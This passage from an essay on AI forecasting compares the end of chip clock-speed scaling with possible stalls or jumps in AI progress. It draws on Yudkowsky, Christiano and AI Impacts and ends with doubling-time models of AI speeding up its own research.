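The table assumes that one method replaces the other, but methods can also multiply each other's effects. A processor's performance on parallel work is roughly the number of cores times the speed of each core. If both grow 20 percent a year, performance grows 44 percent. If one stops growing, performance grows only 20 percent a year unless the other's growth rises to 44 percent. Growth in cores per socket did speed up enough to keep Linpack performance growing at a constant rate. Combining several sources of AI progress, as Patel and colleagues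 expect, therefore maintains the old pace only if the remaining sources grow faster when one slows.

### Where chips and AI differ

Companies had to design and manufacture new chips, and then millions of programmers had to change their software. After canceling Tejas, Intel took about a year to start selling its first dual-core processors, even though it was already working on them. An AI method can spread much faster because only a few companies train the leading models and they already own the computers. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

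Faster spread of new methods makes a long stall less likely, but it can make a jump larger. If a company tests a new method on 1 percent of its computers and then runs it on all of them, the method gets 100 times as much computation almost at once. Training computation usually takes about three years to grow that much. Alexander similarly argues that developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT scaling up, and that a future method could use computers that already exist.

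Copying an AI model is also far quicker than manufacturing chips. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that each copy usually replaces software that was only slightly worse. Fast copying can magnify an existing jump in progress but doesn't create one on its own.

AI's economic effects could be smoother than progress in the technology itself. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow-moving institutions to hold back most economic gains even if AI ability improves suddenly. Christiano expects broader effects earlier, because companies can use AI in factories, power equipment and data centers. In either case, sales figures might not show a sudden change inside a laboratory.

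#### Money from another market

Video game players paid for years of improvements to GPUs. AI researchers could then adopt a mature product that their own small budgets could never have funded, which made a jump in AI progress more likely.

Most possible successors to today's AI methods have no separate market of that size. They have to attract money while they are still worse than the current method, which favors gradual adoption but could also cause a stall if companies neglect them for too long. Christiano adds that technologies that have received little investment are easier to improve, so a neglected method might advance quickly once a large company took it up. Byrnes's proposed method would avoid the funding problem because it would cost so little to develop.

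#### A softer limit

Dennard scaling ended because of the thermal behavior of electrons, which engineers could not change at a price most buyers would accept. Pretraining's limits are less firm. A shortage of chips explains part of its recent pause, and companies can build more. The shortage of text may also be less severe than it looks. Patel and colleagues estimate that Meta holds about 100 times as much data as the public internet, though it may not be able to use that data legally, and that people upload 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day.

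Nobody has shown that such data would be as useful as good text. But if progress from pretraining can speed up again, this older source of growth will fade more slowly than gains in clock speed did, or return after a pause. Either would give new methods more time to develop and make a stall less likely.

#### No fixed unit

AI ability has no equivalent of the flop and the joule, units that mean the same thing in every decade even if people disagree about which program to run. When Christiano proposed comparing the speed of AI progress in different years, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky doubted that the first measure would reveal anything important.

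Thorstad mentions a claim that the intelligence of AI systems grew 33-million-fold in 50 years. That figure equals 25 doublings, one every two years, so it matches the growth of hardware under Moore's law. It does not measure how much better the systems became at thinking.

Because AI progress has no unit, it is easier to defend describing it as either smooth or sudden. Yudkowsky observes that people can always find some part of a process that changed continuously. Someone who expects a jump can also choose a task on which AI went from failing to succeeding. A forecast is a fair test of either view only if the forecaster names the measure beforehand.

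#### AI that does AI research

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 remark by Yudkowsky that it would be odd for Moore's law to stay exponential once the computers doing the research were themselves improving. Human engineers did most of the chip research throughout the period of Dennard scaling. AI can increasingly take part in its own development, which pushes toward acceleration and makes a long stall less likely.

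Suppose AI performance takes 12 months to double, and each doubling also makes research twice as fast. If every doubling needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 24 months in total, so growth of this kind must soon reach some limit. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes 12 months.

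The semiconductor record suggests how much harder AI research might become. Research productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years while transistor counts doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI research became 14 percent harder with each doubling while its speed also doubled, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to about seven and then to four. On these assumptions, Thorstad's figure is too small to prevent acceleration.

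The assumption that research speed doubles is much more doubtful. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate events. Christiano expects the effect to build gradually, because AI that helps researchers a little will come before AI that helps them a lot. He also counts only the improvement in overall output, after allowing for the steps that remain slow. Under Amdahl's law, if a fifth of the work still had to wait for people, experiments or new chips, research could never become more than five times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest.
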